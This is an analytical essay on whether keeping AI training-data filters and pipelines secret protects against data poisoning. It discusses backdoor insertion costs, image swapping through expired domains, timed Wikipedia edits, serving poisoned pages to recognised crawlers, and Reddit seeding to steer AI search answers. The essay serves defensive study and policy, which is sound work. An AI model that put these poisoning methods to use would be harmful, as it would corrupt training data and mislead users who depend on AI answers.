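Programmers have long argued about whether publishing a program's code helps attackers find holes more than it helps defenders fix them. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* concludes that publishing the code makes no difference under ideal conditions. This argument first appeared in Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*.

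The argument treats security holes as bugs that people find by testing at random. If tests hit bug *i* at a rate *E*ᵢ, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* tests is e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Testers find the easy bugs first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. In a large program with many bugs, the chance that the next test finds one is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

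Now suppose that closing the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Against the same set of bugs, an attacker's tests succeed only 1/λ as often. But the defenders' *t* tests have also achieved only as much as *t*/λ tests on open code, so more bugs remain:

attacker's chance per test = *K* ÷ (λ × *t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

The λ cancels out, so the attacker does equally well in both cases.

This assumes that secrecy hinders the defenders as much as the attackers. A model developer's staff can always read their own filters, so secrecy slows only outsiders. Anderson considers a similar case in commercial software, where staff test the code first, and argues that a much larger number of outside testers soon does far more testing than they did. Secret data filters have no such outside testers. If staff do *a* hours of testing and outsiders would add *b* hours once the filters were open, Anderson's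 formula gives an attacker a chance of *K*/(λ*a*) against closed filters and *K*/(*a* + *b*) against open ones. Open filters are then safer only if

*a* + *b* > λ*a*

Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. If λ is 4, outsiders would have to do more than three times as much testing as the staff. Nobody has estimated λ for data filters.

Anderson also assumes that defenders fix a bug as soon as somebody finds it, which fits poisoning badly. A programmer can usually fix a bug without losing anything users want, but a developer who learns that polite comments praising a tyre brand pass the filters can't block them without losing honest comments too. If defenders can't act on what they learn, openness mostly helps attackers. Weaknesses with a simple fix, such as missing hashes, are much closer to Anderson's ideal case.

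The number of possible attacks also matters. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker can use any of them, so finding one takes only about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours removes only about 1,000 bugs and has almost certainly missed the one the attacker found. Someone planting text has a similarly wide choice of wordings and websites.

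### Is a corpus like a cipher?

Each crawl takes a different sample of the web, and a developer could also change its filter settings every time, which would make it harder to predict which pages get through. But an attacker doesn't need to predict them exactly, as they normally would with a secret key, and can be wrong about most pages and still succeed. Someone who comments on 6,300 pages and fails on 6,050 of them still gets 250 documents into the corpus.

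Keeping secret which pages will be included makes an attack more expensive but doesn't stop it. An estimated 4% of pages with comments are included, so an attacker who could identify those pages in advance would need about a twenty-fifth as many comments. The table shows the effect on two attacks, at 1 to 5 cents per comment.

| Attack | Documents needed | Cost without advance knowledge | Cost with perfect knowledge |
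|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | 250 | $63 to $315 | $2.50 to $12.50 |
| Changed preference, if the share of the corpus matters | 3 million | $760,000 to $3.8 million | $30,000 to $150,000 |

Perfect knowledge of the pipeline would save the backdoor attacker about 300 dollars at most, which is unlikely to decide whether the attack happens. It would save the attacker who needs a lot of text at least 730,000 dollars, so secrecy is worth far more against that kind of attack. The real savings would be smaller, because even an attacker who has all the filters can't know which pages the next crawl will sample.

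Open filters give attackers part of this knowledge. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run publicly released filtering tools, and note that the makers of Olmo (the Allen Institute's open models), DCLM and FineWeb publish both their exact data sources and their tools. They say that nobody has yet analysed how much this helps an attacker. They tried to get more comments through the filters by rewording them and failed, which suggests that this openness helps an attacker little with wording.

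A developer could follow Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing the filter code but keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them, much as Ou and Samavi's spam filter switched at random between settings. This would make an attacker's earlier tests less reliable, but only somewhat. Large changes to the thresholds would let in junk or discard good pages, so the changes must be small, and text that passes comfortably under one setting will probably pass under the next.

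### Published lists and timetables

Both attacks that Carlini and colleagues described depend on published information. To swap pictures in an image dataset, an attacker needs the list of image addresses that the dataset's maker publishes. To time an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker uses Wikimedia's live statistics on the snapshot's progress and the public edit history, which gives the exact time of every edit. The list and the edit history are hard to withdraw because nobody can download such a dataset without the list, and Wikipedia's editors use the history to find and undo vandalism.

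The defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed leave this information public. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order, only the order would have to stay secret, and Wikipedia could change it for every snapshot, like a cryptographic key. To protect image datasets, maintainers would publish more than before by adding a hash for each image.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets now come with hashes of the pictures, but three later image indexes had no hashes. LAION had also released a version of one collection with hashes that covered only the text of each address and caption, so replacing a picture would not have changed them. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the snapshot weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

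Publishing the paper probably helped defenders more than attackers, because a fix existed and attackers had no obvious way to profit. Anyone who checks the new hashes is now protected from swapped pictures. The paper may have given somebody the idea of buying expired domains to swap pictures, though its search had found no earlier attacks.

### Crawlers that websites can recognise

Many crawlers identify themselves by name to each website, so the owner can block them or send them different text from what human visitors see. Poison Fountain's volunteers rely on sending different text. The documents found in Common Crawl's archive came from the developer's own address, so they don't show that this works on a volunteer's site.

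A download program can be just as recognisable when it doesn't send its real name. Carlini and colleagues found that the most popular program for downloading image datasets always identifies itself as the same version of Firefox, released in February 2020. An attacker could send poisoned pictures only to visitors that report this version, and someone who checked the address in a current browser would see nothing wrong.

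Changing the program's name would not be enough to hide it. In an average month, 2,401 internet addresses requested pictures listed in CC-3M from the researchers' domains. The researchers checked which pictures each address had fetched and found 64 addresses that seemed to be downloading the dataset. They used six unrelated domains, but say that checking requests for three pictures would have worked almost as well. An attacker who owns several domains could therefore recognise a downloader early enough to poison the later pictures.

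A developer could look for such tricks by fetching a sample of pages twice, once under its crawler's name and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the text. Staff would have to sort through many harmless differences caused by things like advertising or the visitor's location. Disguising the crawler all the time would defeat the simplest tricks, but it would also prevent site owners from blocking the crawler by name, which might lead more of them to sabotage the data.

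### What outsiders can check

Graf and colleagues could estimate the inclusion probability for comments only because the Allen Institute had published Dolma 3's filters, including the quality classifier and its thresholds. Graf and colleagues have also published their own code. A commercial developer can repeat the analysis on its own filters, but outsiders can't, so they can't tell whether those filters let through one comment in 25 or one in 1,000.

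Outsiders can also search an open corpus for poison, which is how researchers found the gibberish page from the Nepenthes tarpit in FineWeb. They can't search commercial corpora, which is why the origin of the fraudulent web addresses in AI-written programs remains unconfirmed. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data of its Olmo models that match a model's answer word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, but it gives investigators a passage to investigate first.

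The best example of an outside audit leading to a correction involves illegal pictures rather than poisoned data. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,673 references to images of child abuse in LAION-5B in late 2023. LAION immediately withdrew the dataset and later released a corrected version, which gives a hash as well as an address for each of its 5.5 billion pictures. LAION says the removals made no significant difference to the dataset's size. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned* quotes a message from before the audit in which LAION's lead engineer said the team had tried to remove such material but couldn't guarantee that it had found everything.

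Openness also allowed Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues to investigate hateful content in LAION's datasets in *Into the LAION's Den*. Auditing for poison is harder, because an auditor can recognise an abusive picture or a racist caption, but a planted recommendation for tyres may look exactly like an honest one.

### Model weights and search results

Publishing a model's weights lets an attacker run unlimited trials on their own computers, although Muhamed and colleagues were able to run enough trials through a tuning service without the weights. Outside defenders depend more on open weights than attackers do, because they can't inspect a model's internal features through a chat window. But if someone later finds a backdoor, the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

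Secrecy protects even less at retrieval. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov designed their WARP attack for an attacker who can use the same search engine as the agent but knows nothing about the agent's prompts, its language model or how it ranks passages. In their experiments, the attacker had somewhat more information, because the researchers chose the target pages by watching the agents' searches. An outsider can't watch a commercial agent's searches but can read its citations, for example by asking Gemini's agent several related questions and seeing which pages recur. Google could hide the citations, but then users couldn't check the answers and investigators would find planted text harder to trace.

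Business announcements also reveal where AI companies get their data. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) describes Reddit's agreements to supply data to Google, for a reported 60 million dollars a year, and to OpenAI. Both companies announced their agreements in 2024. Sellers can therefore learn from the news that Reddit is a good place to post, even if the companies keep their filters secret.

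### What happened after the WARP draft

No good fix for WARP existed when a draft of the paper came out, so publication was harder to justify than for the image datasets. The paper gives two reasons for publishing: people were already manipulating AI search through user-generated content, and defenders need to understand a weakness that comes from the basic design of these agents.

The WARP researchers later wrote that communities changed their moderation after the draft appeared. This suggests that the draft helped defenders, but the evidence is thin. They cite 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, which is about one community, r/biohackers, where people discuss supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators announced new rules in late May 2026 and blamed companies that were using the community to influence AI answers. 404 Media covered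 the WARP draft about a week after that article, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. The moderators may have seen the draft before the press did, but PPC Land's detailed account of their decision doesn't mention it.

The new rules stop members from starting separate posts about hormone therapy or peptides, compounds that companies sell for uses such as muscle growth and anti-ageing. Members can still discuss both topics in weekly threads, which gives the moderators fewer places to watch.

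The moderators described two kinds of promotion to 404 Media, according to PPC Land. In the simpler kind, a company's account or a person it pays recommends a product in the comments. In the other, an agency posts a vague question that everyone has an opinion on, waits for the thread to become popular and then adds mentions of a brand. The accounts often have a long history of posts on other subjects, so they look like ordinary members.

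A moderator later sent 404 Media another example. Someone had asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After people replied, the poster added a link to the app. The moderator deleted the thread, and believes that the app's makers started it and used bots for some of the comments.

In WARP, by contrast, the attacker adds a sentence to a thread that is already popular. Building a popular thread takes more work, but the seller controls the opening post, which an agent is more likely to read than a comment at the end.

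Nobody has measured whether these campaigns changed any assistant's answers. The moderators inferred the sellers' aim from the pattern of posts, and sellers also profit when human members read the threads. The new rules don't remove older threads, so AI systems can still find whatever sellers planted in them. One moderator also worried about punishing honest members. Reddit replied that it has been detecting manipulation for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them.

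Established sellers probably learned little from the draft, because at least one firm, RedRover, already advertised automated Reddit posts as a way to appear in AI answers. Newcomers may have learned more, especially since the press coverage described what kind of wording works.

Anderson gives examples of both good and bad effects of publishing attacks. Security vendors often fix a weakness only after publicity forces them to, and one vendor spent the whole notice period before publication arguing about which department was to blame. AI companies may need similar pressure, judging by how Google and OpenAI dismissed the report on fake support numbers. But Anderson also describes the processors banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. For most of their 20 years on the market, few people outside the payment industry studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others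 soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

### What disclosure laws reveal

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary for general-purpose models. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, a developer must name the large public datasets it used and its own crawlers, give the months in which those crawlers collected data, and list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires only a high-level summary. It covers the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, and whether the developer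 cleaned it.

Neither summary would help an attacker much. If a developer had scraped 18 million domains, its European list would name 1.8 million of them. The tyre promoter could learn from it that the developer uses large, well-known websites, but could safely have guessed that already. Website owners can already see the names of crawlers in their own logs. An attacker would learn more from the filters' code, their thresholds or a list of the pages that passed, but neither law requires developers to publish those. The domain list could be more useful to an attacker targeting a small language, if a few sites supply much of its text.

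The same lack of detail makes the summaries nearly useless for finding poison. A researcher who suspects that scammers' documentation taught a model a fraudulent address could learn that the developer had scraped GitHub, but not whether the documentation was in the corpus. A developer could answer that question without publishing the corpus by letting researchers submit a passage and telling them whether it appears. It would have to vet them, because an attacker could use the service to find out which planted texts had got through.
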